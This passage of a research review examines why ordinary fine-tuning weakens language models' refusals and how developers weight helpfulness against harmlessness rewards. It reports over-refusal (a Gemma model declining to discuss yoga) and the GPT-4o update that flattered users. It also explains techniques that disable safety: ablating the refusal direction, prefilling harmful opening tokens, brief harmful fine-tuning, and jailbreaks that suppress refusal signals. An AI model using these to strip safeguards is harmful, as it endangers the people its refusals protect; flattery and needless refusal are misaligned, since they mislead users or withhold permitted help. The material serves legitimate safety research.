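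Choosing low-conflict examples reduced the damage by as much as a third, so conflict clearly affects how severe it is. Guo and colleagues argue that conflict isn't necessary for the damage, but whether that's right depends on what counts as conflict. The lowest-ranked examples in Alpaca may still conflict with refusals to some degree. The ranking is also based on gradients before training, and drift can create new conflict during training, as it did in the two-weight model. Still, the experiment shows that filtering out the worst examples in advance would not have protected this model.

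### What changes in the last layers?

Guo and colleagues think that the fine-tuned model still registers a request as harmful, but that its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in this Llama model. Each layer adjusts an internal state, and the model converts the final state into probabilities for the next token.

Their first piece of evidence is that Fisher information in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions.

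They also used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They compared the strongest token typical of refusing with the strongest token typical of complying. In the safety-trained model, refusal overtook compliance in the late layers. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher. This is good evidence that the tendency to refuse was still partly there but was outweighed. But a list of refusal words can't show whether the model still recognises that a request is harmful.

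For a causal test, they used activation patching. They ran both models on the same harmful request and copied the state at one layer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, at the point where the reply begins. The measure was how much of the difference in the final preference for refusal this restored:

effect = (margin after copying − fine-tuned margin) ÷ (safety-trained margin − fine-tuned margin)

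Here the margin is the refusal signal minus the compliance signal. Copying the state after the last layer from the safety-trained model into the other model gave an effect of 96.9%. Copying in the opposite direction made the safety-trained model favour compliance.

The result at the last layer is almost guaranteed. After that layer, only a rescaling step and the conversion to token probabilities remain. If these were identical in the two models, copying the state would reproduce the safety-trained model's first token exactly, and the effect would be 100% whatever else fine-tuning had changed. The missing 3.1% is mainly due to slight changes that fine-tuning made to those two operations. The effect would be nearly 100% even if the damage were in the tenth layer, because the copied state includes the results of all earlier layers.

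Copying at earlier layers is more informative. The effect grew with depth and became dominant only at the end, so the fine-tuned model's later layers must have undone much of what the earlier patches restored. But each patch replaced the state at only one position, and later layers could still use the fine-tuned states from the rest of the request. A stronger test would put the safety-trained weights of the last few layers into the fine-tuned model and have it generate whole answers. If refusals returned, the damage would have to be in those layers.

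### Ten examples bring refusals back

Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning left the underlying representations intact. As with the ten refusals that Zheng and colleagues used, this interpretation needs to be tested against a model that never had safety training.

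Starting the reply with an apology, without changing the weights, also reduced harmful compliance. It fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256. These drops alone are weak evidence that safety training survived, because even a model trained only on ordinary text might naturally continue "I'm sorry" with a refusal. The difference between the two models is stronger evidence. Both received the same apology, so the first model's greater tendency to refuse probably came from its additional safety training, some of which must then have survived.

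*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* finds that a model's loss landscape for harmful content stays much the same after fine-tuning with LoRA or other methods. This likewise suggests that training shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it.

The recovery results don't show whether the repaired models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because Guo and colleagues report no test of over-refusal. They report that general ability was mostly stable during the repair, but they measured it with multiple-choice questions, which researchers usually score by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers. A model that refused every request in conversation could still do well on such a test. The models also had little ability left to preserve. The repaired model with 10,000 extra safety examples scored 28.1% on MMLU, close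 to guessing, and its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 66.5% to 55.8%.

Eiras and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data and tested the resulting models for over-refusal, using 50 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo. Safety examples reworded to match the format of the task prevented harmful answers most effectively, but they typically led to more refusals of these harmless requests than other safety examples did. Even so, the models refused fewer of them than the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had refused 78%. Restoring that model's behaviour exactly would also restore its mistaken refusals.

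## Whether the model loses its knowledge of harm or stops acting on it

When a model starts to comply with harmful requests, its internal states may no longer distinguish those requests from harmless ones (erasure), or they may still do so while the model refuses less (disconnection). The refusal rate doesn't show which change occurred, because both make the model comply with more harmful requests.

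If training erases the model's knowledge of harm, its internal states for harmful and harmless requests should become harder to separate, most of all in the models that comply most. A developer would then have to teach the distinction again across every kind of harm. If training only disconnects that knowledge from the model's answers, the states should stay separable however much the model complies, and the change should occur somewhere between the request and the answer. A few refusals might then be enough to repair the model, as the repairs with ten examples suggest.

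Zheng and colleagues describe forgetting in similar terms:

task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge

Task alignment here means the ability to apply knowledge to a particular task. The plus sign does not mean literal addition, since a model with all the knowledge but no ability to apply it would score zero.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

At each token and layer, a model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in that space that controls refusal. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the states at the end of the chat template, the fixed text that follows a request and opens the assistant's turn. The direction is a difference between two averages:

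r = average state on harmful instructions − average state on harmless instructions

They computed r at every layer and template token and kept the version that best controlled refusal. To remove it from a state x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

new x = x − (u · x) u, where u is r scaled to length 1

In 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction r stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. When Arditi and colleagues built the removal into the weights, the models lost most of their refusals but kept nearly all their other abilities. The edit isn't always enough, though. An edited Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters carried out 79.9% of harmful requests without its default safety instructions but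 only 22.6% with them.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) qualifies the idea of a single refusal direction. It computes directions for 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they differ, although they seem to share a core.

A larger problem is that r is computed by comparing harmful with harmless instructions, so it could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated them by studying harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The model's internal states for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests at the last token of the request, but closer to those for other accepted requests at the last token of the template, just before the answer. The earlier state therefore seems to reflect harm, and the later one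 seems to reflect whether the model is about to refuse. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a causal test in which they told the model that a user wanted to make a bomb and asked whether this could cause harm. The possible answers were "Certainly" and "No", and the model normally answered "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", as expected if that direction represents harm. Adding the refusal direction also changed it to "No". Adding a direction that represented harm would have reinforced "Certainly", so the refusal direction apparently only makes words of refusal more likely.

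When Zhao and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests, the harmfulness signal barely changed. However, *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, work by suppressing the harmfulness and refusal directions before the answer begins.

### How little safety training may change

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers forced the base model, which has had no safety training, to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. This supports the doubt about the apology test of Guo and colleagues.

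Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the chat models and their base models assigned to each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that. If a chat model's reply began with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the model often continued it, which raised the attack success rate from near zero to over 50%. They argue this happens because safety training rarely includes answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, so the model has little chance to learn to make that switch.

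Later training can quickly undo such a shallow change. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the first tokens of its responses changed most. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) uses shallow alignment to explain why the losses Zheng and colleagues studied are easy to reverse. But safety training doesn't have to be this shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged preference training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and the difference persisted well into the answer.

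### Why the probe has to stay fixed

If ordinary fine-tuning causes disconnection, the harm signal at the end of the request should survive while the signal just before the answer weakens. Cao and colleagues tested this on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They made 120 with LoRA, using five ordinary datasets and three random seeds for each model. They made the other 18 by fully fine-tuning two of the models on three datasets.

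Cao and colleagues read the internal states with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a state by a learned weight and adds up the results. It labels the request "harmful" if the total is high and "harmless" if it is low. They fitted the probes on 864 requests to each original model, at every layer and at both token positions. They then applied the probes, without refitting them, to the fine-tuned versions on 576 other requests.

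Suppose a state has only two numbers, and the original model represents harmful requests as (1, 0) and harmless ones as (0, 0). If fine-tuning moves the harmful requests to (0, 1), a probe refitted on the new model will separate the two groups perfectly, but a probe frozen from the original model that reads only the first number will find no difference. Refitting tests whether the information is still readable, while freezing tests whether it is readable in the original way. If a frozen probe keeps working, that is strong evidence against erasure, but if it fails, the information could have been erased or moved.

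The original probes were almost perfectly accurate, so accuracy could hide a large loss of separation. Cao and colleagues instead measured how far apart the two groups' scores were:

separation = (average harmful score − average harmless score) ÷ typical spread within a group

retention = separation after fine-tuning ÷ separation before

A retention of 1 means the frozen probe separates the groups as well as it did in the original model. The retention for each fine-tuned version is the median over layers in the second half of the network, excluding the last few.

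### Intact at the request, weaker before the answer

At the last token of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions. It did not fall as harmful compliance rose, whereas erasure would have made it fall. One version of Ministral-8B complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, but the frozen probe still separated harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before.

At the last token of the template, just before the answer, however, median retention was 0.38 in the 84 versions whose harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 points, and 0.87 in the other 54. With its original cut-off, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token in the versions with weakened refusals. At the end of the request, it missed no more than 3%.

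Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had stayed in place. In the versions with weakened refusals, the gap between the average scores shrank to 0.53 of its original size, and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives 0.41, close to the measured 0.38. The signal before the answer was much weaker, but a random harmful request still scored higher than a random harmless one at least 98% of the time.

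The table shows how often each dataset weakened refusals across seven of the models and gives detailed results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All the training used LoRA, and the ranges cover three seeds.

| Training data | Versions with weakened refusals | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: retention at the request | Llama: retention before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 21 of 21 | 34.4–59.0% | 1.04–1.06 | 0.27–0.29 |
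| Dolly | 18 of 21 | 34.0–57.6% | 1.03–1.04 | 0.30–0.34 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | 35.8–42.7% | 1.04–1.05 | 0.28 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3 of 21 | 0.3% | 1.00–1.02 | 0.94–1.02 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | 1.0–1.4% | 1.01–1.02 | 0.89–0.91 |

All three exceptions for school maths came from OLMo-2-13B. Training on GSM8K raised its harmful compliance from 1.0% to between 24% and 36%, and its retention before the answer fell to between 0.20 and 0.23, the lowest of any LoRA version. The signal therefore tracks changes in refusal more closely than the type of data. The same pattern appeared when three copies of Qwen3-14B were trained on Code-Alpaca with different random seeds. They complied with 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8% of harmful requests, and their retention was 0.51, 0.48 and 0.37, respectively.

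The signal does not measure compliance consistently across models. Versions of Qwen3-32B with weakened refusals retained 0.57 to 0.76, more than some Gemma versions that had largely kept their refusals.

Full fine-tuning damaged refusals more, raising Llama's harmful compliance to between 53.5% and 84.4%, but it did not erase the distinction at the request. Retention was between 0.98 and 1.05 at the request and between 0.23 and 0.26 before the answer.

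In the models that Cao and colleagues tested, versions with weakened refusals began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. In five of the eight models, the difference was visible by the halfway point. The change therefore begins well before the last layers, where Guo and colleagues claim the damage lies, though those layers may still matter.

### Following individual requests

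Cao and colleagues scored each request on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. Before fine-tuning, the request for help robbing a bank scored 1.02 just before the model answered. The score fell to 0.52 in the copy of Llama fine-tuned on Alpaca, and that copy wrote the plan. It was 1.01 in the copy fine-tuned on school maths, which refused.

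Three other requests to the copy trained on Alpaca had different outcomes.

| Request | Position at the request | Position before the answer | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| List tools for collecting email addresses from websites | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.01 | Complies |
| Explain how to steal personal information for fraud | 1.23 → 1.37 | 0.97 → 0.99 | Refuses |
| Explain how to grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.30 | Declines with a warning |

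The request about bacteria fell further than the one about the bank, yet the model refused the bacteria request and complied with the bank request. The position before the answer shows a tendency but does not determine what the model will do.

Across the models with weakened refusals, the harmful requests they carried out had a median position of 0.39 just before the answer, compared with 0.62 for those they refused. At the end of the request, the median for the ones they carried out was still 0.95. The original model's scores were a poor predictor of which requests these models would carry out, so these were not mainly borderline cases from the start.

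### Does the probe detect harm?

A probe can separate harmful from harmless requests without detecting harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on public collections of harmful and harmless requests, including the four that Cao and colleagues used. The probes were over 98% accurate on requests from the same collections. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases was usually over 95% accurate.

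Wang and colleagues then rewrote the harmful requests to make them harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had been 99.5% accurate on one collection classified only 20.6% of the rewritten requests correctly. It labeled most of the others malicious, apparently because of how they were phrased.

If Cao and colleagues' probes also rely on phrasing, their success after fine-tuning is much weaker evidence that the model still recognizes harm. Fine-tuning puts no pressure on a model to discard information about how a request is worded, so such a probe would keep working even if the model had lost any concept of harm.

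Cao and colleagues tried to rule this out. Matching harmful and harmless requests by length made no real difference. On XSTest, which pairs dangerous requests with similar-sounding safe ones, median retention at the request was still 0.96 where refusals had weakened. The results were less reassuring for requests from collections the probes had not seen. The probes were weaker on these even in the original models, and when applied at the end of the request with their original cut-off, they flagged only 27% to 51% of the harmful ones. After fine-tuning, median retention at that position was 0.84 where refusals had weakened and 0.94 where they had not.

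The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows which cues a probe picks up from easy data, but the internal states may contain better information that the probe didn't need. The bomb test by Zhao and colleagues is stronger evidence for a representation of harm, because changing the state along that direction changed the model's answer to a question about harm.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, also found that models' internal states contained information beyond word counts. They trained models on up to 100 harmful examples and tested them with frozen probes. After training on 100 examples, the probes scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one between 75.0% and 99.5% of the time. A classifier based on words alone did so about 84% of the time, and the probes beat it in 67 of 72 tests.

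In the same study, probes on three base models, which had never had safety training, reached 91% to 94% on this measure, compared with 95% to 98% for the chat models built from them. Most of the ability to separate the requests therefore comes from pretraining, so its survival doesn't show that safety training survived. Safety training mainly added a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and later training weakens that tendency.

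### The case for erasure

The strongest evidence that something is lost comes from the position just before the answer. Where refusals had weakened, median retention there rose from 0.38 with frozen linear probes to 0.67 when Cao and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the fine-tuned models. The new probes recovered a little under half of the lost separation, so some of the information had moved. None of the linear probes they tried could recover the rest. A frozen nonlinear probe retained 0.51, which suggests that part of the change is too complex for a frozen linear probe to capture.

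This position matters because the model chooses the first word of its answer there. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that the tokens that open the assistant's turn carry a much clearer safety signal than the tokens of the answer itself. Losing that signal could be serious even if the model's earlier states are intact.

But not all of the loss concerns harm. Cao and colleagues also froze a probe that detects whether a request is long or short. At the position before the answer, its retention fell to 0.58 where refusals had weakened and 0.72 where they had not. Fine-tuning changes how the model starts its answers, so it disturbs many kinds of information at this position. Loss of the harm signal follows the loss of refusals more closely than loss of the length signal does.

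In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the refusal direction itself changes. They trained three chat models on a mixture of reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue, recomputed the direction during training, and measured its angle to the original. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply in the first pass through the data, and the drift was strong in the deeper layers. A direction can drift without being lost, as in the example with two numbers, where it turns by 90 degrees and the two groups remain perfectly separable.

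The fall to 0.84 on unseen collections also hints at some loss of knowledge at the request. So does a result from OLMo-2-13B after training on school maths, where the outputs of some internal components lost up to 18% of their separation. These losses are small compared with the rise in compliance, but they mean that the knowledge can't be called intact for every model and every request.

More aggressive training might erase more of a model's knowledge of harm. For full fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues used 200 steps and a lower learning rate than Guo and colleagues, who trained on 5,000 examples for about 1,250 steps. Llama lost most of its measured knowledge in that longer run. It may well have lost some of its knowledge of harm too, but neither study tested this with probes.

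### Does the weaker signal cause the compliance?

A probe shows what can be read from a model's states, which may differ from what the model uses. A request's length can also be read from the states just before the answer, but that doesn't mean the model refuses requests because they are long. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position.

The signal changes early. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, median retention before the answer had already fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. We would expect this order if the change in the signal caused the compliance, but it could also arise without a causal link, because a probe registers small shifts, whereas a refusal turns into compliance only when compliance becomes more likely than refusal.

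Two studies together make it more plausible that changes along the refusal direction cause the loss of refusals. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing this direction stops refusals. Cao and colleagues measured the same kind of direction in their models and found that the separation between harmful and harmless requests along it fell to 0.43 of its original value where refusals had weakened, but only to 0.88 elsewhere. Separation along Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction stayed at 1.01 times its original value in both groups. Du and colleagues also found that penalizing movement along the refusal direction reduced the loss of refusals. However, their penalty applied to every layer and every token of the answer, so it may have limited other harmful changes as well.

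A direct test would be to restore the missing part of the signal in a fine-tuned model and check whether the model again refuses harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Researchers could also try to trigger refusals using the signal that survives at the request. Cao and colleagues leave that for future work.

They tested only supervised fine-tuning, in English, on models with up to 32 billion parameters. They did not test reinforcement learning, which often comes last in commercial training. They tried one model that reasons before answering, and probes on it showed the same contrast between the two positions. But after training on instructions, the model almost stopped reasoning, so they couldn't fairly compare its refusals before and after.

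### What "overwrite" can mean

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) asserts that fine-tuning text models overwrites both their detection of harmful content and their refusals. Cao and colleagues cite this paper, but their results contradict the claim about detection, at least for the kinds of training they tested.

Unlike LoRA, full fine-tuning overwrites the model's original weights. Yet in Llama, the signal before the answer fell almost as far with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, so the loss of that signal doesn't depend on overwriting weights.

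"Forgetting" fits best when it refers to the learned response. In their experiment with invented biographies, Zheng and colleagues found that the first 150 steps of new training changed the weights in much the same directions as the earlier question-answering training had. They conclude that these steps undid the earlier task alignment but left the facts intact. Refusals may behave similarly. Current evidence suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can overwrite part of the habit, learned in safety training, of refusing harmful requests, but leaves most of the model's ability to recognize them, which it had largely acquired before safety training.

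## Training for both objectives at the same time

If a model forgets its refusals because a later training stage contains none, an obvious remedy is to train for helpfulness and harmlessness together. In the first version of the two-weight model, gradient descent on the sum of the two losses reaches (1, 2), which serves both objectives and which sequential training missed. Joint training works there because every step includes the harmlessness gradient. If the weights drift and damage refusals, the total loss rises and later steps correct the drift.

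Joint training protects against forgetting only while it lasts, so later fine-tuning on everyday instructions can still weaken refusals. Helpfulness and harmlessness can also interfere with each other during joint training because they share the same weights, and the developer has to decide how much each objective counts. A bad choice can make the model harmful even without any forgetting.

### How the scale of a reward decides the outcome

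Developers who use reinforcement learning usually combine several reward models with a weighted sum:

combined reward = w₁ × helpfulness reward + w₂ × harmlessness reward

The rest of the training works as in ordinary RLHF, but two reward models can score answers on very different scales. Suppose they score two possible answers to a harmful request as follows.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum with equal weights | Sum after dividing each reward by its spread |
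|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | +4 | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| Refusal | −4 | +1 | −3 | 0 |

The harmlessness model ranks the answers correctly, but equal weights still favour compliance because the helpfulness scores are four times as far apart. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation (4 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness) produces a tie. The model should refuse, so harmlessness still needs the larger weight, but any larger weight is now enough. With the raw scores, it would have to be more than four times the helpfulness weight.

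The scale of a reward is a poor measure of its importance. Under the usual formula for reward models, a gap of 8 points means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 99.97% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The gap therefore reflects how predictable the annotators' choices are. If annotators disagree more about harm than about helpfulness, adding the two rewards without rescaling them gives harm less influence, however serious it is.

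### The GPT-4o update

A change in the mix of rewards probably caused an update to GPT-4o to make ChatGPT sycophantic. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the release was complete.

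According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

This looks like misweighted rewards rather than forgetting. OpenAI says each update involves new post-training, which starts from a pretrained base model, so a model trained this way has no earlier restraint on flattery to forget. One of the rewards had restrained flattery, but the others outweighed it. Adding old examples of candid answers would therefore do little good while the combined reward still favoured flattery.

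Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.6 higher. With either new signal alone, the candid answer's total is still 0.4 higher, but with both, the flattering answer's total is 0.2 higher. This would fit OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial individually. However, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't publish the weights or the results of training without the new reward.

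OpenAI's usual tests didn't catch the problem. The update generally did well on automated evaluations, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

### Normalising each reward separately

Many developers now use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes each one more or less probable according to its advantage:

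advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

When training for several objectives, developers often add up the rewards and then calculate the advantage. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this order loses information. Suppose the model writes two answers, and two rewards each give an answer 0 or 1. If the first answer scores 0 on both rewards and the second scores 1 on only one, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second answer scores 1 on both rewards, the advantages stay the same, although the answer is better.

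GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. The better answer then gets an advantage of 0.71 for succeeding on one reward and 1.41 for succeeding on both. A final normalisation across the batch keeps the totals in a stable range. In a small Qwen model trained to use software tools, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. The experiments covered tool use, mathematics and coding, but not harmlessness.

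Normalising within a group could distort the reward for harmlessness. If two cake recipes get safety scores of 0.99 and 1.00, the method stretches this trivial difference until it counts as much as the difference between bomb instructions and a refusal. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) instead uses a fixed scale, calculating each reward's average and spread once, from answers the model writes before reinforcement learning starts. This is meant to keep the scale steady while the model changes, but it would also keep trivial differences small.

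Normalisation also can't repair a bad reward. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which proposes another normalisation method, acknowledges that the method doesn't correct biased or misspecified rewards and that its results still depend on the weight the developer gives each reward. An average can also hide a failure on one important criterion if the other scores are high. *RVPO* (2026) therefore penalises variation among an answer's rewards. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, RVPO scored higher than GDPO at each model size, averaged over five random seeds.

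Even after normalisation, changing the weights on the objectives may not have the intended effect. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems in no more than 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, and the model learned to do that first. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit.

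Rewarding short answers only if they were also correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer who puts harmlessness first could similarly reward helpfulness only when the answer is safe.

### Rewarding helpfulness only in safe answers

OpenAI adopted a version of this idea for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies two scores, each between 0 and 1:

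reward = helpfulness × safety

The table compares this product with a sum, using invented scores for three answers to a harmful request.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

When the reward is the product of the helpfulness and safety scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero. But a refusal with a helpfulness score of zero earns no more than full compliance. OpenAI's helpfulness model therefore also gives credit for indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the refusal or a safe alternative. The product also lets helpfulness make up for a partial loss of safety, so a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 earns as much as a completely safe answer that is half as helpful.

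OpenAI had previously trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Its o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting fireworks material, but refused a more malicious-sounding version that asked for the same information. When a model can only comply fully or refuse, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on every such dual-use request. Allowing a general answer without the dangerous details removes part of that conflict.

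Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches in models otherwise trained the same way, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new approach made answers to dual-use requests safer and kept safety about the same on malicious ones. Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. The new model did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal activities, but its unsafe answers tended to be less severe.

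Human reviewers compared the models on 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful 30% of the time. The new approach changed both the reward and the supervised fine-tuning examples, so these results don't show how much the multiplication contributed.

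OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 confirms that the company used this training in the released models. GPT-5 scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also differs from o3 in architecture, data and general ability, so these results are weaker evidence for the method than the controlled comparison.

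### A limit on average harm

Developers can also set a limit on harm and make the model as helpful as possible within it. *Safe RLHF* introduced this approach for language models in 2023. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. The cost model learns from comparisons and from labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe, so that harmful answers score above zero and harmless ones below. The goal is to

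maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. The method combines the goal and the limit in one expression, which training tries to make as large as possible:

average helpfulness − λ × (average cost + d)

λ rises when the model exceeds the limit, making harm count for more, and falls when the model stays within it, so training doesn't keep encouraging unnecessary refusals.

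The limit applies to the average cost because a limit on every answer would be hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. A model can therefore meet the limit while still giving some harmful answers. In the example with two answers, suppose compliance has a cost of +1 and refusal a cost of −1. If the model complies with probability p, its average cost is 2p − 1. With d = 0, it can comply half the time and still meet the limit, because the refusals offset the harmful answers. Setting d to 0.8 lowers the maximum compliance rate to 10%. In real training, the average covers many prompts, so very safe answers to some requests can offset harmful answers to others.

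After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a model built on Meta's LLaMA, fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found its answers much more helpful. These improvements came from more than the limit, because each round added new comparisons, and from the second round researchers also wrote prompts to expose the model's weaknesses.

Safe RLHF also did better than training with any of seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low or very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. In principle, a fixed weight equal to the final λ could produce much the same model, but Safe RLHF has the practical advantage that it finds a suitable weight during training and can adjust it as needed.

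Labelling helpfulness and safety separately also helped annotators agree. They agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, but on only 61.7% of single overall preferences.

### Interference inside a reward model

Better weighting can't guarantee that one network will learn both objectives well. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF to test this. They trained separate copies of three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2 on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both, with three random seeds each.

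They then took every test item that at least one of the two specialists had judged correctly and counted how many the mixed model also got right. The mixed models got 57% of these items right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because the specialists got some items right by luck. If all three models guessed at random between two answers, the mixed model would get only 50% of these items right.

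The losses also varied widely between tests. The mixed models kept 96% of the correct judgements on one set of ordinary instructions and 87% on refusals of offensive requests, but only 24% on a test where the wrong response answers a similar but different instruction.

The results on XSTest's dangerous and safe requests are more encouraging.

| Training data | Correctly prefers a refusal | Correctly prefers an answer |
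|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

Each specialist mostly prefers the same kind of response whether or not the request is dangerous. The mixed model does worse than each specialist on that specialist's kind of request, but it is the only model that does reasonably well on both kinds. Its average over the two columns is 75%, compared with 51% and 52% for the specialists.

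To look for a cause, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the neurons that were most active in each specialist on its own kind of data. The two specialists shared about half of these neurons, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by at most about one point.

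They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored each pair of tests +1 if both copies changed the model's accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average score on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04. The specialists' activity in the shared neurons therefore has opposing effects on harmlessness tasks, but there is little sign of this on helpfulness tasks. Some opposition is unsurprising, because one specialist nearly always favours refusals and the other nearly always favours answers. The experiment doesn't prove that a mixed model must inherit the specialists' conflict.

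The models were also small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the interference may shrink as models grow. On held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, the smallest SmolLM2 mixed model was about 6 percentage points less accurate than the average of its two specialists, while the largest was 1 point less accurate. This matches what Bai and colleagues found in their larger reward models. GPT-2 didn't show this trend, and its largest version had the biggest gap, though that mixed model's accuracy varied widely between seeds.

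### Combining gradients instead of rewards

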